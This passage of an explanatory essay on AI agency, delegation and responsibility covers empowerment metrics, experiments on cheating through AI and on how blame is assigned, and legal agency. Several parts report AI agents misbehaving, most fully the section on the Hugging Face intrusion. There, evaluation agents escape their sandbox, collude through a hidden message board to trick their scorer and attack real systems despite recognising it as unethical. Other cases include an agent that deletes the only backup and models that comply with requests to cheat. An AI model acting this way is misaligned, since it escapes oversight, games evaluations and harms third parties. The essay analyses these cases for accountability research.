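*I(A; O)* is the information that the action *A* carries about the observation *O*, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Empowerment is about 1.58 bits if three actions lead to three different observations, and zero if they all lead to the same one. In the simulation, the measure distinguished designs with no agency, intermediate agency and high agency. But it measures what a system could bring about, not what it pursues, so an agent with many options could score highly even if it chose among them at random.

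The simulated agent has beliefs and preferences in the sense that its designers wrote numbers for them into the program. This makes its choices easy to explain, but it does not show that the agent understands what cheese is. AlphaGo's policy network also counts as an agent because its goal is much shorter to describe than its workings, but comparing the length of those descriptions does not test for understanding either.

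The tests do not detect experience either. MacDermott's mouse exists only in a mathematical model, and a real mouse that made the same choices would get the same score. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' work, calls this kind of definition functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does and not whether the system has experiences.

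Passing these tests also doesn't make a system accountable. A toddler who wants a biscuit will go to the kitchen, follow the tin if her father moves it, and try another way of opening it if the lid sticks. She would do well on most of these tests, but nobody would hold her responsible for taking the biscuits as they would an adult.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

All these tests require someone to decide what counts as the system, its actions and its goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency can therefore be measured only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices that they consider arbitrary. They adapt the conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* into four properties and argue that each depends on such a choice:

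- Boundary: a stick can count as part of the person who is using it or as part of her surroundings.
- Source of action: whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. Even a rock can be described as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs some further principle to exclude goals like these.
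- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The last choice determines the answer for the cloud-bill agent. If only changes to the model's numbers count as adaptation, the agent did not adapt that night. If changes in its commands count, it adapted when it responded to the provider's refusal to delete a running machine by switching the machine off first. The engineers could agree on everything in the logs and still disagree about whether the agent adapted.

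If Abel and colleagues are right, any test that separates agents from devices depends on such choices. The results can still be objective in a more limited sense. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither measurement is a matter of opinion. Once engineers agree on a frame, they can likewise be right or wrong about whether a robot adapts. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues have not defined a reference frame mathematically or formally proved their claim. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention the option of preferring frames that predict or explain behaviour well. This would exclude the rock's supposed goal, which doesn't help anyone predict where the rock will roll.

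The argument that agency depends on the observer is less convincing for living things. Describing a bacterium differently does not change what keeps it alive. Abel and colleagues replace the original account's condition of self-maintenance with the looser requirement that a system have some goal, which makes their argument easier to make. An AI agent does not maintain its own boundary, so people have to decide whether "the agent" means the model alone or also includes its tools, its record of the task and the software that runs it in a loop.

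## What does delegating to a machine do to human intentions?

The tests described so far examine machines, but researchers have also run experiments on people who give machines instructions and on people who judge the results. These measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether a person intended a result, whether they feel they caused it, and whether other people see them as its cause. For example, a man who orders flowers through an app intends them to reach his mother. He may feel he did very little, while his mother gives him all the credit.

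### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people cheat more readily when a machine does it for them. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. A participant who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents.

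In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report die rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Others chose one of three sets of example data to train the program: one was always honest, one was sometimes too high, and one reported only sixes. A third group set a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of those who had the choice delegated, and their results were almost the same. Later, 390 people wrote instructions in plain language.

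| How the participant reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | 75% |
| Through plain language (later study) | 75% |
| Through example data | 50% |
| Through a general goal | 15% |

The researchers then gave the plain-language instructions to 975 people and to language models. Both usually complied with requests for honesty. When the instructions asked for full cheating, many people reported the true rolls instead, although they could earn up to 50 cents by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent.

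Another experiment replaced the dice with income that participants had earned by sorting numbers. They had to declare this income and pay a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the dice task.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance. The most effective one explicitly prohibited misreporting in that task and came at the end of the user's instructions, where a dishonest user is unlikely to put it. These models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

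### Getting a result without asking for it

Many people avoid profitable lies because they do not want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. Köbis and colleagues use this reluctance to explain why cheating varied with the way people instructed the program. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to state the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the program decided how to make the money.

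The explanation fits the low honesty rates for the dial and the example data, but it leaves two results unexplained. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent even when participants had to spell out every false report, which the researchers had not expected. Plain language also allows people to hint at what they want, yet it produced no more cheating than explicit rules. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers.

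The percentages are also hard to compare because participants had different numbers of options. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so choosing at random would give an honesty rate of about 14 per cent, close to the rate the study found. With the three sets of example data, it would give 33 per cent. Participants probably did not choose at random, and the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of these categories. But a dial labelled "maximize profit" may also suggest that maximising profit is acceptable. Changing the labels made little difference, although the new ones still mentioned profit.

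Most participants who chose profit could foresee the false reports, which bears on whether those who used the dial intended to cheat. They knew how the payments worked, and the program could increase the profit only by misreporting. For the example data, a separate group of people mostly predicted correctly how a program trained on each set would behave. The manager in the cloud-bill case, by contrast, did not know that the backup existed. Since the researchers assigned people to the dial or the rules at random, the two groups presumably started out about equally honest. The way of giving instructions therefore seems to have affected how many of them acted on a wish for more money, even though it did not hide what would happen.

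Others can sometimes detect an intention behind vague wording. The people who wrote the plain-language instructions said what they wanted the agent to report for each roll, and by this measure 25 per cent of the instructions were requests for some cheating. Independent raters put the figure at 40 per cent. The raters may have seen dishonesty where there was none, or some writers may have understated what they wanted.

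The experiments involved small sums and a task with only one obvious way to cheat. Everyone who gave instructions was in the United States, and nobody had to work with the agent again. In real delegation, a manager may sincerely want only a legal saving and still get an illegal one, which the dice task hardly tests. People also delegate by choosing who or what will do a task. In a supplementary study, participants who could see agents' past reports before picking one preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

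### The feeling of having done something

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. They distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is usually in the background, as when someone flips a switch and takes it for granted that she turned on the light. The judgement comes afterwards, when she considers whether she or a timer turned it on.

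Researchers measure the judgement by asking people to rate how far they caused an event. To measure the feeling, they often use intentional binding, an effect that Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. When people press a key and a tone follows, the interval between the two tends to feel shorter than it is. In one common method, participants estimate the interval in milliseconds, and the researcher calculates

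*error = estimated interval − actual interval*

If the tone comes 500 milliseconds after the key press and a participant estimates 440, the error is −60. A negative error indicates binding.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) uses this method to study people giving a computer commands. It describes work from 2012 in which a little computer assistance preserved people's sense of agency, but a lot reduced it, even when it helped them reach their goals. Research on automated air traffic control produced similar results.

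In their main experiment, 50 people played a simple online game. A participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved that way, resulting in a gain or loss of 10 points. In some rounds participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

Binding occurred between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. After adjustment for interval length, the average errors were about −42 and +31 milliseconds, respectively. Such adjustments normally make the errors average about zero over the whole experiment, so the difference between the two intervals is better evidence than either figure alone. Choosing the direction did not significantly affect binding.

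The participants mostly said that they had caused the ghost to move when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when the computer had chosen. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions cannot rely on them to do so instinctively. They suggest adding friction, such as a step that makes people stop and think. For instance, a cloud provider could require the manager to read a list of disks before an agent erased them.

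But the participants who denied causing the movement were partly right. The ghost moved only because they pressed the space bar, but they had no influence over where it went. A person who gives an AI agent a goal has more control than they did, because she influences the result, but less than someone who also chooses the steps.

Giving orders to people can weaken the feeling too. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment with pairs of people in which the leader's action prompted the follower's. The leader showed binding for what the follower did, but neither showed it for the final outcome. This loss may therefore have more to do with acting through someone or something else than with machines in particular.

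### What does binding measure?

Haggard and colleagues thought that binding depended on intention, partly because the effect reversed when magnetic stimulation of the brain made people move involuntarily, so that the interval between the movement and the event felt longer than it was. But *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* also mentions an experiment in which binding disappeared when people were led to believe that their action had not caused the event. This suggests that binding depends on a belief about causes.

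Later research supports that reading. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* cites a study in which children aged 4 to 11 showed about as much binding when a machine started the sequence as when they did. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reports that recent studies found comparable binding without any intended action. It argues that the brain's inferences about causes can also explain the magnetic-stimulation result. Some studies of adults still find more binding for people's own actions, so intention may have a small effect.

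Woolford and Suzuki (2026) found in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* that binding and reported agency can diverge almost completely. Forty-six students pressed virtual buttons using motorised arms that let them feel the button and any pull from a partner. Each student worked alone, shared control with another student, and shared control with a computer that picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it. Afterwards they rated their sense of agency from −3 to +3.

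| Condition | Average rating | Average estimate of a 500-millisecond delay |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.57 | 489 |
| With another student | 0.24 | 507 |
| With the computer | −2.24 | 491 |

Students felt far less agency with the computer, but among the 41 who reliably tracked the delay between button press and tone, estimates of that delay did not differ significantly overall. Woolford and Suzuki think binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time, mainly reflects how predictably the result follows the movement. The button felt the same and the tone followed the same way in every condition, even when the computer did most of the pulling. When two students shared control, however, those who reported more agency also showed more binding and tended to lead the movement. The computer had its own target and took no instructions, so this was closer to a machine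 overriding a person's control than to delegation.

*Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) gives another reason for caution. Across four experiments, binding fell as people learned when to act, though only when the feedback was imprecise but stable and the event used to measure binding was irrelevant to the task. If binding simply tracked control, one would expect it to rise as people got better.

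The measure has a more basic limit for long delegated tasks, because these experiments used delays of less than a second, whereas the manager's agent worked all night. Researchers could still ask her the next morning whether she thought she had caused the deletion, but her answer would be a judgement.

A person can also feel like the author of a choice that someone else steered. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) discusses magicians' "forcing", in which a spectator picks the card the magician wanted and still feels that the choice was free. The paper separates authorship of a decision, an action and an outcome, and notes that binding concerns only the link between action and outcome. An AI agent that offers its user three plans, with the one it favours at the top, could influence her similarly. She might feel that she chose freely, and she would intend the plan she picked, but a different list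 might have led her to pick another.

### Who steers a chat?

A person talking with a machine can feel that it has intentions even when other people planned what it would do. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and gave it hidden goals for each conversation. Over a month, 22 adults chatted with it for about 75 hours in 192 sessions. In later interviews, the researchers gradually showed participants Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of them.

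Yun and colleagues sorted what happened by whether the person, the chatbot or both together had agency, in each of four respects:

- Intention: forming a goal, such as getting someone to talk about a meeting.
- Execution: carrying it out, for instance by asking how the meeting went.
- Adaptation: adjusting to the reply.
- Delimitation: setting limits, such as refusing to discuss a subject.

Control moved back and forth within a conversation. If a participant gave a short answer, Day might press for more or change the subject. If a participant tested it by claiming to have eaten a pencil, it might joke along or ask for a serious answer. Participants could always leave. Some felt "pushed" when Day kept asking about their feelings. They thought it was deliberately trying to take over when it said it was bored and wanted to change the subject. One participant said Day had a mind of its own.

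Learning about Day's instructions made some participants feel more in control and disenchanted others. The disenchantment is understandable, because the researchers had written the strategies that participants experienced as Day's intentions. The study measures perceived agency in a small group, so it cannot establish whether Day intended anything. It does show that people can be wrong about whose plan they are responding to, even after weeks of conversation.

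### How observers divide the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In the first version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money, and the system decides to hack. In the third, the system also chooses the goal, because it is seeking power. About 160 people each read one version and rated the system and the user from 0 to 100.

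| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The user's ratings fell sharply when the system chose the means, and barely changed further when it also chose the goal. Based on these results, observers would probably see the cloud-bill agent as the main cause of the lost backup, because the manager set only the goal.

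The system's independence may only partly explain why people blame the user less in the second version. She asks for a crime in the first version but for something harmless in the second, so people may also blame her less because she intended nothing wrong. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a user who hopes the system will hack but deliberately doesn't say so, like the participants who turned the dial to profit. If observers blamed her as little as the innocent user, vague instructions would protect her reputation while getting her what she wanted.

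When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants consistently rated the person as more of a cause, even when the two had performed the same action. Adding the system's developer to the story reduced the user's ratings but not the system's. Participants also rated the developer as a strong cause, although the developer's work came long before the hacking.

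Other experiments give mixed results on whether people blame machines more than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, but also one about farming in which they blamed a robot less than a person or company that had made the same decision. Whether people blame the machine more seems to depend on the setting and on what they expect the machine can do.

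Blaming the machine can also affect how people judge everyone else involved. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in stories about accidental harm involving AI, such as lost data or a voice-cloning scam. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

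Nguyen and colleagues found that some of the system's share of the blame often went to the user or the victim, rather than all of it going to the company that deployed the system. This happened in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation. The range is wide partly because what counts as a shift is debatable. Suppose a juror gives the company 50 per cent of the blame, the user 20 and the system 30, then changes this to 70 for the company and 30 for the user. The user's share has risen by 10 points, but about 9 of those would follow from dividing the system's share in proportion to the other two.

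In the cloud-bill case, a juror who first blamed the agent might later assign more fault to the manager, or to the other team for keeping only one copy, even though nobody's intentions had changed.

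## Who is responsible when an AI agent does harm?

Experiments with jurors show how people assign blame, but people can assign it wrongly. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if she had control over what she did and knew the relevant facts. A nurse who injures a patient because someone knocks her arm lacks control. If she injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle, she lacks knowledge. But ignorance is a poor excuse when it is her own fault, for example if the label was correct and she never read it.

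In the cloud-bill case, nobody seems to meet both conditions. The manager did not pick the disk or know about the backup, and the company that trained the agent's model did not know that either existed.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that machines that learn while they operate can do harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility. The argument starts with ordinary devices, whose manuals describe what they will do and so pass control from the manufacturer to the operator. An operator who burns her house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

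A learning machine does not fit this division, because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gained on Mars. A lift that learns a building's traffic might also strand an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, yet be unable to predict any particular trip.

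Matthias argues that better engineering would not remove the problem. A system that learns by trial and error must make errors to learn, so an error doesn't necessarily mean the design is faulty. People also cannot read what a neural network has learned as they could read a list of rules. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents this gap as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

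Unlike the lift, the cloud-bill agent ran on a model that had stopped learning before it was put to use, so the developer could have tested the same model that the manager later relied on. The agent's actions were still hard to predict because they depended on what it found in the firm's records. Matthias's argument therefore applies to such agents, though less strongly than to a machine that rewrites its own rules during use.

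### Do people answer for the risks they create?

Many critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that a person can deserve blame for a harm she did not foresee in detail if she knew, or should have known, that she was creating a risk of that kind. An owner who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites someone, even though she could not predict whom. Likewise, whoever let the agent delete machines permanently could have foreseen that it might delete the wrong one, even without foreseeing the loss of that particular backup.

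Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. But he treats this as separate from responsibility for what a lift did on a given day, and adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. The dispute is therefore mostly about harms that occur even though everyone took reasonable care, which critics regard as accidents. Matthias himself says that if a technician loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. A critic can ask why losing the learning vehicle should be different.

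Another of his cases makes the gap more plausible. A robot pet learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. People are more likely to look for someone to blame for an injured child than for a lost vehicle, but wanting to blame someone does not show that anyone deserves it. What counts as reasonable care also changes. After a few reports of agents erasing data, a manager who lets an agent delete machines unsupervised has less of an excuse. The gap should therefore shrink as people learn how agents behave, unless agents change faster than people learn.

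Blame is also only one form of responsibility. Philosophers have distinguished gaps in blame from gaps in explaining one's conduct to others, in answering to the public, and in the duty to prevent harm. Even if nobody deserves blame for the lost backup, somebody at the firm can explain the loss to the other team and change the agent's permissions.

### Collaborations that people lead

In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Sven Nyholm accepted that self-driving cars and military robots have a kind of agency, since they pursue goals in response to their surroundings. But he thinks they don't act alone, because people set those goals, supervise the machines, and can stop or update them. He describes this as a collaboration in which people are in charge and bear most of the responsibility. This is a little like an adult taking a child along on a burglary. The child may do some of the work, but most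 people would blame the adult.

Nyholm determines who is in charge by considering whose goals the machine serves, who can take over from it or stop it, and who understands how it works. These criteria point to different people in the case of the cloud-bill agent. The agent was pursuing the manager's goal, but its developer understood it better, and the firm's engineers controlled its permissions. Nyholm's account makes it likely that a person is responsible but does not settle which one. It is also less persuasive when nobody can intervene, because being in charge may then mean little more than having started the machine.

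### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that designers could prevent responsibility gaps by building systems that remain under "meaningful human control". Campaigners against autonomous weapons had made the phrase popular, but nobody had agreed on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
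- Tracing: an investigator can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

An agent can track a person's reasons without anyone watching it. If it spared a disk because the disk held the only copy of something, it would be tracking the manager's reasons even while she slept. Someone who approves every step may still lack control if she cannot understand what she is approving. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and asks whether a programmer who approves a large change written by an agent has meaningful control over it. The paper recommends keeping such changes small enough to review, deciding which choices an agent must refer to a person, and recording who approved what.

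Critics doubt that organisations can meet these conditions in practice. People who supervise machines get tired, trust them too much and lose the skills needed to take over. A decision that emerges from many exchanges between a person and a machine may also be impossible to trace to one person. Tracking is harder still, because nobody yet knows how to make a system respond reliably to moral reasons. But a system that fails the conditions does not automatically leave a responsibility gap, since somebody decided to use it anyway.

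### Triadic agency

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's account of responsibility includes the machine's contribution without blaming the machine. They distinguish causal agency, which artefacts have because they bring about effects, from intentional agency, which they attribute only to people. "Triadic agency" combines the two. It involves a user who has a goal, a designer who takes on the task and makes an artefact for it, and the artefact itself, whose operation brings about the result. The user, in their account, is whoever commissions the artefact, who may not be the person who operates it.

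One example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that used the car's sensors to detect an emissions test. The software turned the exhaust-cleaning equipment on during a test and off in ordinary driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the permitted level.

Volkswagen's top managers were the users in this triad, the engineers were the designers, and the defeat device was the artefact. The managers wanted a car that met both the emissions standard and their own performance targets. They said that the engineers realised the engines could not do both without a large investment, were afraid to say so, and added the device on their own initiative. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that even if true, this account would not necessarily clear the managers, who had intentionally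 set the goals and created a culture in which engineers feared the consequences of failure.

All three parts of the triad belong to the agency that produced the fraud, but Johnson and Verdicchio hold only people responsible. They regard responsibility as a way of getting people to behave better, so they think it should fall on those who can make harm less likely. Punishing an engineer may deter other engineers, but a defeat device can't be deterred by blame.

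Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI system and tells it to make the car pass the emissions test without making it more expensive. The system invents a defeat device, and the managers hear only that the car has passed. Although the system is now the designer, Johnson and Verdicchio consider its agency purely causal. They admit that they can't decisively rule out that computation could amount to an intention, but they see no good evidence that it could.

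The managers are still the users of the AI system. To find out who else might be responsible, Johnson and Verdicchio look at a second triad, the one that produced the system. The managers may have asked for a system that solved problems whether or not its solutions were legal, or the software engineers may have neglected to find out whether it would have to obey the law.

Unlike in the real fraud, perhaps nobody in the imagined one meant to cheat. The triads still help investigators find the people who set the goal and built the system, but if nobody meant to cheat, something else has to explain why those people are responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio rely on negligence, such as giving an AI system a goal without adequately limiting how the system may reach it. A negligent person need not intend any harm, but she must be capable of acting intentionally and have taken less care than she should.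 The triad does not specify how much care is enough, so investigators have to get that standard from somewhere else.

The parts of the triad are also more loosely connected in the cloud-bill case. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their managers wanted and tried to provide it, but the developer of the agent's model had built it for many customers with different goals. The triad also has no obvious place for the cloud provider, whose setting erased the disks, or for the team that kept only one copy. Investigators can add further triads, and Johnson and Verdicchio are confident that the chain will always lead back to human decisions. But every artefact can be traced back to human decisions, including a forger's pen, and that does not show that the pen's designer did anything wrong.

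### Can the machine be a moral agent?

Floridi and Sanders (2004) propose a "mindless morality", a way to judge machines without first finding a responsible person. In their view, anything that meets their definition of an agent and can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind. They compare such machines to search-and-rescue dogs, which people praise for saving lives. Because these agents lack intentions, Floridi and Sanders call them "accountable" rather than responsible, meaning that the agents are the source of the good or evil and that people may repair, disconnect or delete them because of it.

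Floridi and Sanders's practice of calling some programs moral agents is useful when hundreds of programmers have contributed to a harmful program and none of them did anything clearly wrong. But people can recognise that a program is harmful without calling it a moral agent. Crook, for example, calls a recommendation program "adversarial" if its success depends on users acting against their own considered goals, whatever its developers intended. Floridi and Sanders also do not hold their machines responsible, so these machines are not moral agents in the usual sense.

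Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. They cannot be moral agents because moral action starts from the agent's own intention, and computers have none. But unlike stones, they are not morally neutral, because designers build purposes into them and users add their own. The defeat device, for example, embodied its makers' intention to deceive. Johnson worries that people who call such a system a moral agent will overlook its makers.

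Both sides would switch off a harmful program, and neither thinks it is responsible in the way a person is. Much of their disagreement is about whether calling a program a "moral agent" does more to clarify the harm or to hide the people behind it. Johnson's view is most convincing when somebody built the harmful purpose into the program. It explains less about a habit that training produced without any designer intending it, though she could still blame the designers for releasing the system without examining its habits. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that artificial agency can matter in law without making a machine a moral agent.

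### Moral crumple zones

Even when responsibility stays with people, it may fall on the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one version of this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, according to Elish, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

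One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room indicator seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. Many accounts blamed the operators, whose mistakes were partly due to misleading instruments.

Approval steps for AI agents could create new crumple zones. Suppose the firm responds to the loss of the backup by requiring a junior engineer to approve every deletion, and the agent sends her 300 requests a day. If another backup disappeared, the approval record would lead investigators to her, even though she had very little real control. Such a record is a fair basis for blame only if the approver had enough time and information to refuse.

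### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The tests had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. The agents exploited a series of flaws to leave their isolated test environment, reach the internet and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Nobody had told the agents to carry out this attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), most or all of the agents involved had received tasks from a set called ExploitGym. They were instructed to attack a particular program through one particular weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. But some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave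 messages for one another. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation. METR's findings a month later are consistent with this but less reassuring, because the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because nobody had authorised harm to real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

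A person who knowingly broke into a company's computers could not excuse herself by saying she meant no harm. It is much less clear whether an AI agent's written reasoning expresses such knowledge. Even if it does, the people who trained and ran the agent may share responsibility, as an employer may for an employee's burglary.

At first the intrusion looks like a responsibility gap. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" in its technical report, and it did not connect them with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. But Matthias's argument requires that people could not have predicted the danger, and staff at OpenAI had seen signs of it for weeks:

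- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

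Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. As in the cloud-bill case, the relevant knowledge was spread across different people. Philosophers call this the "problem of many hands", and it is much older than AI. The unpredictability of a learning machine was not what kept these people from telling each other what they had seen.

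The view that people are responsible for the risks they create fits the incident well. OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards and did not monitor their reasoning, although it did so in many other settings. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, so nobody could have been expected to fix them. But a company that tests how well agents break into software should expect some agents to attack the wrong target.

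Nyholm's account also suggests that OpenAI is responsible, since its staff started the tests and could stop them. It explains less about how the agents worked with each other. METR found that one agent coordinated several large projects and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. The people in charge of the evaluation did not know about this collaboration.

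In Johnson and Verdicchio's terms, OpenAI's staff were both users and designers, and the agents were their artefact. Since nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion, the company's responsibility depends on whether it took enough care. The creators of ExploitGym also contributed to the intrusion by including impossible tasks, but this does not make them negligent because, as METR points out, it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is exploitable.

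The intrusion clearly failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because many agents gave more weight to each other's messages than to the limits people had set. OpenAI now writes that companies must keep AI systems "under meaningful human control", but does not define the phrase. It is introducing clearer rules about who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These measures should make tracing easier. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without human involvement. This would still be compatible with the tracking condition if the shutdown happens for the reasons people care about.

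OpenAI also deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it. Floridi and Sanders could describe this as holding the model accountable, while Johnson could describe it as withdrawing a faulty product. Either way, OpenAI's next steps had to include changing how it trained and monitored other models.

The on-call staff who advised against stopping the run in June could easily become a moral crumple zone, because they were close to the events and a reader looking for a culprit might look no further. They had some control, since they had linked the activity to the run, but others had designed the tests and chosen the safeguards. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to warnings, and does not single out the on-call staff.

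The company is less consistent about how much fault it admits. In the blog post, it writes that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report, published the same day, that they "could have". Only the first wording admits that people failed to do something they ought to have done. In the blog post, the company also describes the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is accurate, but it may lead readers to overlook the decisions that people did make, given how readily people in experiments blamed an AI system that chose its own means.

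Outsiders cannot yet check much of this. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on one of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that any important removals are marked. The agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, all of which bear directly on human responsibility. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved. METR could not run the main model in this case because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

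## How does the law attribute what an AI agent does?

Judges can usually decide disputes about machines without asking whether a machine has intentions, because they attribute what the machine did to a person or company and then decide what that person or company owes. This works well when a rule depends on what happened or how careful somebody was, but less well when a rule requires that somebody knew or intended something and only software was involved at the time.

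### Why a program is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who represents another person, the principal, in dealings with third parties. For example, a letting agent may sign a lease for a landlord. Desai (2026) compares this meaning with the one computer scientists use for software. A legal agent has the power to change the principal's legal position, and the relationship depends on consent.

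US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that the Restatement requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Both must also be persons, a term that includes companies and governments. A program cannot hold rights or owe duties, so the law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

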